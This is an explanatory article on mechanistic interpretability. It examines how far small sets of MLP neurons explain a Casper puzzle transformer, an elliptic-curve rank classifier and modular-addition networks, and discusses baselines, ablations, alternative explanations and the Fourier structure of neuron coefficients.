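In a transformer with one layer and no normalisation, an MLP neuron's direct effect on the logits is its total effect, because no later layer or normalisation step alters its output. Deleting the neuron therefore changes a logit difference by exactly its contribution. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, published a network of this kind as a puzzle for others to explain. One explanation is based on four of its 1,024 neurons, whose contributions alone give nearly the same answers as the whole model.

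### The challenge

Casper set two challenges in which the task was to look inside a trained network and recover the rule behind its training labels. He chose the tasks himself because he thought researchers too often picked ones that suited their methods, as he explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The first network classified images of handwritten digits. The second, the transformer, takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, followed by a third token that never changes, and outputs token 0 or token 1. Casper trained it on half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and it labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

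The secret rule was a short program. It keeps a score that starts at zero and changes in four steps:

1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Drop the decimals of x^1.5, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the score.
4. If the score is now below −3 and x + y is less than 133, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 30, step 3 subtracts 1 whatever y is. With y = 20, step 1 adds nothing and step 2 subtracts 2, so the score is −3 and the label is 0. With y = 21, step 1 adds 3, so the score rises to 0 and the label becomes 1. The label stays 1 for every larger y.

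On a grid with a row for each x and y increasing from left to right, step 3 produces irregular horizontal bars. The other conditions add two curves and a slanted line that cut across the bars. The label changes at most twice in each row.

### The four neurons

Later that year, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a mechanism based on the MLP neurons. Its author calculated each neuron's output coefficient for class 1 against class 0, then used it to calculate the neuron's contribution for every pair. The neurons use ReLU, so each one can push towards only one class. The author used plots of the contributions to pick four neurons with different roles.

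| Neuron | Class it favours | Part of the row where it is active |
|---|---|---|
| 632 | 1 | Right (larger y) |
| 78 | 1 | All of it |
| 397 | 0 | Left (smaller y) |
| 877 | 0 | Right (larger y) |

Each neuron acts mainly on certain rows, but together the neurons can place a boundary within a row. In row 30, for instance, a neuron favouring class 1 could have an activation of y − 20.5 to the right of the boundary, and a neuron favouring class 0 could have an activation of 20.5 − y to the left. The sum of their contributions would then change sign between y = 20 and y = 21. For a row with class 1 only in the middle, the network could favour class 1 weakly along the whole row and class 0 more strongly at both ends.

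For each pair, the author added the four contributions and used the sign of the sum as the label, with the other 1,020 neurons, the residual stream from before the MLP, and the MLP's output bias all set to zero. This label matched the full model's for 98.7% of pairs, all but about 170. The result was least convincing in the 20 of 113 rows that change label twice, which the author called "quite a mess".

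### How much the agreement shows

Because the calculation uses contributions, the arbitrary scale of the coefficients does not affect it. It supports a sound but limited claim about circuit sparsity, that four neurons are enough to produce nearly all the labels. The 98.7% figure should be compared with simple baselines. Under Casper's program, about 57% of the pairs have label 0, so a model that always answered 0 would be right for about 57% of them. A table that ignored y and gave each x its more common label would be right for about 85%. The four neurons do much better than either, but explanations have less room to differ in accuracy than they would if the baseline were 50%.

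The agreement, like accuracy, also depends only on the sign of the sum, not its size. If the four neurons supplied 2% of the logit difference for every pair, they would still match every label. For similar reasons, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures an intervention's success mainly by the change in a logit difference rather than by the share of predictions that flip.

The author chose these four neurons after seeing what each neuron contributed, but did not search every possible set of four. There are about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ such sets, so if only one in a billion reached 98.7%, about 46 would. The 12,769 pairs are all the possible inputs, so the score is exact and doesn't need the usual check on fresh inputs. But the selection weakens any inference from the score about the neurons left out, because finding one good set is no evidence against there being many others.

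The post gives some reason to expect other equally good sets of four neurons. In its analysis, the neurons whose contribution exceeds 0.5 in magnitude for at least one pair fall into five families. Four families correspond to the chosen neurons, and a smaller fifth favours class 1 on the left. Neurons within a family look much alike. If each of the four main families had 20 interchangeable members, the chosen neurons would be one of 20⁴ = 160,000 equally good sets.

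Redundancy on this scale does occur in trained networks. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied a network that judges whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. When they kept about 50 randomly chosen neurons of the 512 in its last hidden layer and set the others to zero, without retraining, accuracy on the training images stayed close to 100%. The layer has room for ten such sets with no overlap, and any one of them would pass a test of sufficiency. The effect appeared only in wide networks that had been trained with regularisation to zero error, so it may not carry over to Casper's transformer, and 50 random neurons are a much larger sample than four. The comparison is still relevant because it shows that a small set of neurons can be enough for a task even when the neurons outside it are doing the same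 job.

### "These suffice" and "the others do nothing"

The full model's logit difference is S + R, where S is the sum of the four neurons' contributions and R is everything else. The post established that S and S + R nearly always have the same sign. This would be true if R were close to zero everywhere, which is what "the others do nothing" means. It would also be true if R were large and usually had the same sign as S, in which case the rest of the network could produce the labels without the four neurons. Or R could have the opposite sign but be smaller in magnitude, so that the other neurons reduced the four neurons' effect without reversing it.

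One neuron can suffice for the labels even when another is far from idle, as an example adapted from *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) shows. Two neurons always have the same activation, u, and their coefficients are 5 and −4, so together they contribute u. If we keep only the first neuron, the contribution is 5u, which has the same sign as u, so every label stays the same. Yet the second neuron cancels four fifths of what the first one adds, and keeping only the second would reverse every label.

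Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same distinction with logic gates. Each input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary for the output, while each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient. They add that researchers who present a circuit usually don't claim it is the smallest one.

### Experiments that would tell them apart

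The most direct experiment is to remove the four neurons and keep everything else. In this network, this requires no new run of the model, because the remainder R is the full logit difference minus S. The four neurons would be necessary as well as sufficient if the sign of R matched the model's labels only about as often as a constant answer does, and dispensable if it still matched 98% of them.

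Random sets of four neurons would show how unusual the chosen set is. Most would probably do badly because they are unlikely to cover the different roles. A fairer comparison would use matched sets, with either one neuron from each family or neurons with the same signs and similar maximum contributions. If most matched sets scored about 98%, the finding would apply to the families rather than to neurons 632, 78, 397 and 877 in particular. Such controls can change a conclusion. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects factual errors in language models from their MLP neurons, compared each selected set with 250 random sets from the same layers. On one collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons did better than the random average in every model. Elsewhere, the sets selected for a Qwen model did no better than the random average at any size.

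A set of neurons can pass a random control without being unique. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. This changed the model's preferred answer to the intermediate one, France in this example, in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

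In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons had been supplying a nearly constant signal. The four-neuron calculation also sets everything it leaves out to zero. Repeating it with the other 1,020 neurons held at their average activations would separate what those neurons add to every pair from what they add to particular pairs.

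The error in the logit difference would be more informative than agreement on labels. One could plot the full logit difference against S for all 12,769 pairs and fit a line. A slope near 1, an intercept near zero and little scatter would mean that the rest of the network adds almost nothing to the difference. A slope of 50 would suggest that the four neurons are representative of many neurons doing the same thing.

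The selection of the four neurons also needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that common methods produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, and recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives. One could take untrained transformers of the same size, pick the four neurons in each that best match that network's own labels, and measure the agreement. One could also drop the trained model's four neurons one at a time to check whether fewer would suffice. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small could lose about a fifth of its connections with little effect on how closely it matched the model.

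### Another explanation of the same network

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had already solved the challenge by starting from the residual stream instead of the neurons. They fixed each attention head's pattern at its average over all inputs, which left 92.9% of the model's labels unchanged. With attention fixed, the vector entering the MLP is the sum of a constant, a part that depends on x and a part that depends on y. They found two directions in this 128-dimensional space that already separate the classes. The label is 1 if the vector lies beyond a threshold along each direction. On this account, the MLP does little more than compute the AND of these two conditions.

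They tested the explanation by resampling, which means replacing activations with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should not matter. They resampled the other 126 directions, swapped values on the same side of a threshold, and swapped values in one direction when the condition in the other had already failed. With all these changes at once, the model kept about 94% of its performance. This test is stricter than setting the remainder to zero, because the replacements are values that really occur and the explanation has to hold for many of them.

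The two accounts describe different stages of the computation, so both could be right, with the families of neurons computing the AND. They disagree more clearly about attention, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected to be mostly noise. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* reports that letting only one of the eight heads vary raised agreement from 92.9% to 97.1%, and letting two vary raised it to 98.9%. Its hypothesis is that these heads carry an imprecise value of y to the final position.

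The accounts may also differ on nine rows in which the correct label is 1 at both ends and 0 in between. If each of the two conditions either always rises or always falls with y, their AND can produce only one unbroken stretch of 1s per row, so it must get part of these nine rows wrong. But the best single stretch in each row would mislabel only about 40 pairs in total, or 0.3% of the grid. Agreement on labels can therefore hardly distinguish the two accounts, even where their predictions differ.

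Networks far smaller than this one can have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They enumerated its subnetworks and found 85 that performed the task perfectly. Similarly, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeatedly searched five language models for the circuit behind a copying task and found circuits with different connections that were largely interchangeable in function.

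Casper accepted the first solution but marked it "solved" with an asterisk. The solution explained how the model worked without recovering the program. It argued that recovering the program would be impractical because the network had learned to interpolate between nearby training pairs. Casper took this as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn neat programs. He also wanted to know why the model's mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries when it had learned the irregular bars so well. Commenting on the later post, he called its case for the structure compelling and said its analysis of the bars came a little closer to answering this question. He did not choose between the two accounts, but suggested their differences would make an interesting case study.

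The later author was more cautious, and was not certain that the explanation was even partly correct. The author warned that the 98.7% is not a like-for-like comparison, since it leaves out the residual stream and the bias. The author also noted that if the new explanation is right and the earlier one wrong, resampling failed to expose the error. As a check, the author had set a transformer's weights by hand to implement a similar mechanism, and it matched Casper's program perfectly. A transformer can therefore compute the labels this way, but the author acknowledged that the trained network might do it differently.

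## An elliptic-curve classifier: the largest coefficients on uninformative neurons

The four neurons in Casper's network were chosen using plots of their contributions, so that network is not a test of ranking neurons by coefficient alone. Konda (2026) tested this ranking in a small transformer that solves a number theory problem. The five neurons with the largest output coefficients distinguished the two possible answers no better than chance.

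### The task

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Its rational solutions are those in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational solutions, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, all generated by a single solution, apart from finitely many variations. For example, y² = x³ − x has rank 0, and its only rational solutions have y = 0 and x = −1, 0 or 1. The similar-looking y² + y = x³ − x has rank 1.

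Counting an elliptic curve's solutions in remainders gives evidence about its rank. For a prime p, the count includes every pair of x and y from 0 to p − 1 for which the two sides of the equation leave the same remainder after division by p, plus one for a conventional "point at infinity". The Frobenius trace, aₚ, is p + 1 minus this count. Both curves above have eight points for p = 5, so a₅ = 6 − 8 = −2 for both, and this trace doesn't distinguish them. Across many primes, however, curves of higher rank tend to have more points and therefore lower traces. Mestre-Nagao sums use this tendency by adding up aₚ × log(p)/p over all primes up to some limit B and dividing by log(B). They have long helped number theorists find curves of high rank, as Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) recount in *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*.

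Konda's model is a two-layer transformer that takes a curve's first 128 traces, rescaled, and predicts whether its rank is 0 or 1. It classifies more than 99% of the curves in each class correctly. Accuracy hardly changes on test curves that have no close mathematical relative in the training data, so the model has not just memorised families of curves. Such accuracy is normal for this problem. A convolutional network that Bieri and colleagues trained on the same range of curves, with 1,229 traces per curve, reached 99.81%. On a smaller collection, three architectures scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) warn in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that the task is nearly saturated.

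### Two rankings of 512 neurons

The last MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons. After it, the classifier takes the dot product of the final vector with one direction for rank 0 and another for rank 1. Let v be the first direction minus the second, and W₂ the layer's output matrix. Konda defines the coefficient of neuron n as

wₙ = (W₂ᵀ v)ₙ,

which is the output coefficient for the logit difference, rank 0 minus rank 1. A positive value favours rank 0, and a neuron's contribution is again its coefficient times its activation.

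The rival ranking ignores the output weights and asks how well each neuron's activation separates the two kinds of curve. The Fisher score, in its usual form, is

Fₙ = (μ₀ − μ₁)² / (σ₀² + σ₁²),

where μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance of the activation on rank-0 curves, and μ₁ and σ₁² are the same for rank 1. A neuron that averages 4 on rank-0 curves and 1 on rank-1 curves, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, scores 9/2 = 4.5. With standard deviations of 3 it would score only 0.5, because the two sets of activations would overlap heavily. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same number leaves its Fisher score unchanged, so the arbitrary scale that distorts coefficients has no effect here. But a neuron with a coefficient of exactly zero could still have the highest Fisher score in the layer.

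Konda went down each ranking, adding one neuron at a time. For the coefficient ranking, a curve's score was the sum of the top k neurons' contributions. For the Fisher ranking, the score was the output of a linear probe, a classifier with its own weights trained on the top k neurons' activations.

The measure of success was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we label every elliptic curve scoring above some threshold as rank 0, lowering the threshold catches more of the true rank-0 curves but also mislabels more rank-1 curves. Plotting the first rate against the second at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it equals the probability that a random rank-0 curve scores higher than a random rank-1 curve, with ties counting half. If two rank-0 curves score 5 and 3 and two rank-1 curves score 4 and 1, three of the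 four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it and, as Howard and colleagues point out, it does not determine where to put the threshold.

### The comparison

| Neurons | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 to 5 coefficients | The model's own | 0.501–0.507 |
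| The same five and neuron 199 | The model's own | 0.883 |
| Largest 20 coefficients | The model's own | 0.956 |
| Highest 20 Fisher scores | Refitted by the probe | 0.992 |

At 20 neurons, the coefficient ranking puts 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order, and the probe puts 0.8% in the wrong order. The 20 neurons with the largest coefficients do barely better than a single Mestre-Nagao sum, which gets about 5% wrong without any neural network. The gap between the coefficient ranking and the probe closes at about 200 neurons.

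None of the ten neurons with the largest coefficients is among the 100, out of 512, with the highest Fisher scores. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen about 11% of the time. The result suggests that coefficient size is a poor guide to how well a neuron separates the classes, but it is only weak evidence that neurons with larger coefficients separate them worse.

The neurons at the top of the Fisher ranking have a clear function. Neuron 99's input to the ReLU is close to a weighted sum of the traces, and those weights have a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Mestre-Nagao weights. The sum is usually positive for rank-0 curves and negative for rank-1 curves, so the neuron usually outputs zero for rank-1 curves. Two more of the top five neurons compute nearly the same sum.

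### How a large coefficient can make no difference

A neuron helps separate the classes only if its average contribution to the logit difference is different for each class. The gap it adds between the class averages is wₙ(μ₀ − μ₁), where μ₀ and μ₁ are its mean activations on rank-0 and rank-1 curves, so even a neuron with a large coefficient adds little if the two means are nearly equal. For example, a neuron with a coefficient of 2 and mean activations of 3.01 on rank-0 curves and 3.00 on rank-1 curves adds about 6 to the average logit difference of each class, but only 0.02 to the gap. A neuron with a coefficient of 0.5 and means of 4 and 0.2 adds 1.9 to the gap.

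If the first neuron's activation barely varies, the neuron is in effect a constant. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, note that fixing a neuron's output at a constant is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adjusting the next layer's biases. An activation can also vary widely even if its mean is the same for both classes, which would add noise to the logit difference. The jump to 0.883 suggests that the neurons with the five largest coefficients are mostly steady, since heavy noise from them would probably have masked neuron 199's contribution. Some may also be almost always inactive, which would likewise leave the AUROC at 0.5.

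Neuron 199's Fisher ranking is also puzzling. If it comes sixth by coefficient, as the jump straight after five neurons implies, it is one of the ten outside the Fisher top 100. Yet it separates the classes well, at least in combination with the other five. More than 100 neurons may separate them even better, or the Fisher score may understate how well neuron 199 does. A neuron that is silent on every rank-1 curve and active on 76% of rank-0 curves has an AUROC of 0.88, however uneven its activations are. But a few very large activations would inflate its variance and lower its Fisher score. Alternatively, neuron 199 may cancel variation in the other five. Amjad and colleagues give an extreme case in which two neurons each carry no information about the class but together determine it. A score computed one neuron at a time cannot detect this. Measuring the AUROC of neuron 199 by itself would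 narrow down the explanations.

### A one-sided read-out

Konda treats the top 20 neurons by Fisher score as the circuit for distinguishing rank-0 from rank-1 curves. Of these, 17 are more active on rank-0 curves and three on rank-1 curves. With the model's own coefficients, the 20 neurons' contributions sum to 9.71 on the average rank-0 curve and 1.19 on the average rank-1 curve. The circuit therefore indicates rank 1 only by pushing less strongly towards rank 0.

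The model answers rank 0 when the total logit difference is positive, so the circuit's sum alone would label even the average rank-1 curve as rank 0. Since the full model classifies over 99% of rank-1 curves correctly, the rest of the model must contribute a negative amount. An offset of about −5.5 would put the dividing line midway between the averages for the two ranks. This offset could come from the classifier's bias, the residual stream or other neurons in the layer, such as one with a steady activation and a large negative coefficient. Some of the "uninformative" neurons may therefore be necessary for correct answers, even though their activations don't help distinguish rank-0 from rank-1 curves. AUROC would not reveal this, because adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

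In six of the 20 neurons, the coefficient's sign does not match the firing pattern. Neurons 335, 456 and 58 are more active on rank-0 curves but have coefficients between −0.24 and −0.27, so they push towards rank 1. The other three are more active on rank-1 curves but have coefficients of about 0.2, so they push towards rank 0. All six coefficients are small compared with the circuit's largest, 0.83.

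Such a disagreement need not be a mistake. Suppose that s is 1 for rank-0 curves and 0 for rank-1 curves, and m is some irrelevant property that varies from curve to curve. One neuron's activation is 3s + m and another's is s + m. Both are more active on rank 0, but the best way to use them is to subtract the second from the first, which removes m and leaves 2s, so the second neuron should have a negative coefficient. Konda found that the three misaligned rank-0 neurons all correlate best with the trace at 19, and the three rank-1 neurons with the trace at 43. This pattern is consistent with such a correction but does not establish one. If the fitted probe also gives neuron 335 a negative weight, the model's choice of sign is probably sensible.

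Konda reversed the signs of the six neurons and found that the AUROC of the coefficient ranking hardly changed at any k. Konda concluded that the problem lies in the order of the neurons, not their signs. But the reversal could not have changed the AUROC for k up to 10, because none of the six neurons is among the ten with the largest coefficients.

### Is the read-out "sub-optimal"?

Konda interprets the mismatch as a fault in the model, calling its read-out "sub-optimal" because the largest weights fall on neurons that don't help distinguish the ranks. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, that coefficient size is a poor indicator of which neurons separate the classes.

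The order of the coefficients cannot show that a read-out is bad, because rescaling ReLU neurons can change that order without changing any prediction. Even a perfect read-out needs large weights for informative neurons with small activations. Ranking neurons by |wₙ(μ₀ − μ₁)|, the size of the gap each one adds, would avoid this problem.

The two AUROC curves also differ in both the choice of neurons and the weights. The probe's weights are trained for exactly those k neurons, while the model's weights have to work with all 512 neurons and the rest of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect them to do well on a sum that omits most of the terms.

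Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, show how misleading such a comparison can be. They ranked neurons in a multilingual language model by their relevance to grammatical properties such as tense and gender, then paired each ranking with different probes. In about half of their 156 settings, they saw cases in which one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another probe did with its own best ranking. Swapping the pairings would help here too. Applying the model's own weights to the 20 Fisher neurons would show how much of the gap between 0.956 and 0.992 comes from the choice of neurons, and fitting a probe to the 20 neurons with the largest coefficients would show how much comes from the weights.

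The most direct test of the read-out is to refit the classifier on all 512 neurons plus the residual stream and compare it with the original on new elliptic curves. The original is already more than 99% accurate, so refitting could improve accuracy by less than one percentage point. The two AUROC curves also meet at about 200 neurons, which suggests that the complete read-out loses little.

Konda trained 50 models and did the neuron analysis on the one whose outputs were most typical. Any two of the 50 agree on more than 98.8% of curves, but their weights differ substantially. A pattern in one model's coefficients may therefore be an accident of that training run. The finding that the final vector encodes a quantity closely tied to the rank is better supported, because Konda checked it in all 50 models.

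### Ablations that would settle it

A successful probe shows that activations contain information about the rank, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, stresses that the model may not depend on that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could recover the count from the objects' final-layer vectors, but those vectors had no causal influence on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much removing the information it had found would change the model's behaviour.

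The concern is smaller for a last-layer neuron, which affects the logits directly whenever it is active and has a non-zero coefficient. The 20 Fisher neurons widen the average gap between the classes by 9.71 − 1.19 = 8.52, so the model uses them as a group, but individual neurons may have little effect. When Konda ablated neuron 405, the average logit difference on the curves where it is active changed by 0.026, about 0.3% of the group's 8.52. Konda ran the ablation to check the sign of the neuron's coefficient, which the result confirmed. The result also shows that a neuron can rank in the top 20 of 512 by Fisher score and have almost no effect on the logit difference.

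Research on image classifiers gives further reason to measure effects instead of inferring them from selectivity. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared each unit's preference for one class with the damage from deleting it. The correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network for small photographs. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that deleting a selective unit can severely reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When Amjad and colleagues compared neurons within a single layer, as Konda does, they found that more informative neurons did tend to matter more in ReLU networks.

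Fixing each of the ten neurons with the largest coefficients at its average activation tests whether their variation matters. If neither accuracy nor AUROC falls, the neurons are constant or their variation is irrelevant. Setting them to zero instead would show whether they also help set the decision boundary. With no normalisation after the layer, the two ablations differ only by a constant shift in the logit difference, so they must give the same AUROC, and any difference in accuracy comes from moving the boundary. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a further option, replacing the activations with optimised constants so that a poor choice of constant does not exaggerate the drop in performance.

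A test of the 20 Fisher neurons would keep them active, fix the other 492 at their averages and leave the model's weights unchanged. An AUROC near 0.992 would mean that the read-out uses these neurons about as well as the probe does. A much lower AUROC would be evidence for Konda's interpretation, at least for these 20. The reverse experiment, fixing the 20 and keeping the rest active, would show whether the model's performance depends on them. It may not, because several compute nearly the same sum. In one 500-neuron layer that Amjad and colleagues examined, 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full performance, but about 250 had to be removed before the network failed.

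Fixing neurons at a constant can also understate their importance if other neurons compensate. Antverg and Belinkov found that setting 50 neurons to zero in an early layer changed only 1% of predictions for Spanish words with grammatical gender. Shifting the same neurons towards their average values for the opposite gender caused errors in 49%. A similar test could be run here by moving the activations on rank-0 curves to typical rank-1 values, first for the Fisher neurons and then for the neurons with the largest coefficients, and counting how many answers change in each of the 50 models.

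## Modular addition: few frequencies, many neurons

The networks of Casper and Konda each choose between two answers, so each neuron has only one coefficient of interest. A network that adds numbers modulo 113 has 113 possible answers, and each neuron has a coefficient for each answer. In the best-studied network of this kind, hundreds of neurons contribute to the output, but waves of only five frequencies describe nearly all of their coefficients.

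### The network and its coefficient matrix

Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The model's input is three tokens, which are a number a, a number b (both from 0 to 112) and an equals sign. Its MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons, and it uses no normalisation. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model had memorised these pairs after about 1,400 passes through them but began to answer the other pairs correctly only after roughly 10,000, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

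As in Casper's transformer, each neuron's direct effect is its total effect. Replacing the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP with its average left the accuracy unchanged, so the logits are almost entirely a sum of neuron contributions. Nanda and colleagues calculated the neuron-logit map, the full table of output coefficients, which has 512 × 113 = 57,856 entries.

They then applied a Fourier transform along the 113 answers. This rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus sine and cosine waves of 56 frequencies, without losing information. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the answer goes from 0 to 113. Only frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 had a significant size. Keeping one sine and one cosine for each of these five gives a rank-10 approximation of the matrix, in which every neuron's row is a mixture of the same ten patterns. The rank could have been as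 high as 113, but the approximation differs from the real matrix by less than 0.55% of the real matrix's norm.

Most neurons use only one of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 (84.6%), a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation, and the output coefficients of these neurons contained only that same frequency. Frequency 14, for example, has 44 neurons. The coefficient of such a neuron for answer c is therefore close to

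r cos(ωc + ψ), where ω = 2πk/113.

Two numbers, the amplitude r and the phase ψ (where the wave starts), replace 113 coefficients. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes r but not the frequency or the phase, so this description mostly avoids the problem of arbitrary scale.

### How the waves produce an answer

Take one frequency. The embedding represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and represents b in the same way. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum:

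cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb).

The output coefficients then apply a third identity:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc).

For a fixed answer c, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are constants, so a matrix can do this step. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b. It is also 1 when c equals a + b − 113, because 113 steps make a whole number of cycles. This is how the network gets the remainder without dividing.

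A single frequency does not give a clear answer. The table shows cos(ω(a + b − c)) for a = 100 and b = 30, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

| Frequency | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
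| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes 17 from 25, because its wave repeats about every eight steps. Frequency 35 separates them almost as well as any wave could. Among the wrong answers, 33 has the highest total, only about half that of the correct answer.

The trained network fits this account closely. When Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto the ten directions that the output matrix uses, waves in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance along each direction. A sum of five terms of the form cos(ω(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

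They also ablated directions in activation space. Keeping only the part of the activation vector along the ten directions halved the test loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct answer), from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing that part and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. The ten directions are therefore sufficient and, taken together, necessary. For Casper's network, the evidence showed only that the four neurons were sufficient.

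### What a ranking of neurons would find

Each of the ten directions is a weighted combination of all the neurons that share a frequency, not a single neuron. This structure is hard to see from a list of coefficients for a single answer.

Suppose that the neurons of one frequency have equal amplitudes and evenly spread phases. Their coefficients for any one answer c are then r cos(ωc + ψ), with ψ taking values all around the circle. A cosine is near zero for only a small part of its cycle, so only 13% of the coefficients are below a fifth of the maximum in magnitude. For 512 independent Gaussian numbers, the figure would be about 46%. By this measure, the coefficients for one answer are less sparse than noise, even though the matrix has a very simple structure. Equal amplitudes are a reasonable idealisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026)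 reports nearly identical amplitudes across the 512 neurons of a simpler network that adds modulo 23.

A logit difference doesn't reveal the structure either. The difference between two waves of the same frequency is another wave in ψ, whose height depends on how far apart the two answers are. For two answers that differ by 8, every neuron of frequency 14 has a coefficient below 3% of its maximum, so the whole group would fall to the bottom of the ranking. For two answers that differ by 4, the same neurons have coefficients close to their maximum. Someone who examined only the first pair would conclude that these neurons do nothing, but removing their frequency significantly increases loss.

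### Neurons as sample points of an integral

Nanda and colleagues showed which waves enter and leave the MLP, but not how its ReLU neurons turn the input waves into the output waves. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a similar transformer, which adds modulo 59, also has 512 neurons, and always gives a and b equal attention. Its four key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22.

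With equal attention, the input to a neuron with frequency ω (now 2πk/59) and input phase φ is the average of two waves:

½ [cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)] = cos(ω(a − b)/2) × cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so its size scales the whole group's output and we can set it aside. Yip and colleagues noticed that a neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. Its contribution to the logit of c is therefore proportional to

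ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(ωc + 2φ).

The input phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up this expression over many such neurons is a standard way of approximating an integral by rectangles, where each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase sets the position, the expression above gives the height, and the size of its weights gives the width. The exact integral over all phases is

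(2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)),

which is the wave that the network needs.

The integral comes out this way because ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The absolute value of a cosine repeats twice per cycle, so it contains a wave of double the frequency, which changes ω(a + b)/2 into ω(a + b). The coefficients, with their doubled phases, pick out that wave, and the x/2 part cancels across the group. He and colleagues found the same dependence on the symmetric part, |x|/2, when they replaced ReLU in their trained network without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, roughly the chance level for 23 answers, with x or x³, which have no symmetric part.

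Every term in such a sum is small. For frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054, which implies about 116 neurons. A typical rectangle therefore has an area of at most about 0.054, while the sum for the correct answer is 0.67. On any input, about half of the neurons are off, and some of the active ones contribute negatively to this sum. In the exact integral, the positive part is 0.94 and the negative part is −0.28. The result depends on adding many small terms of both signs, and no single neuron's contribution resembles it.

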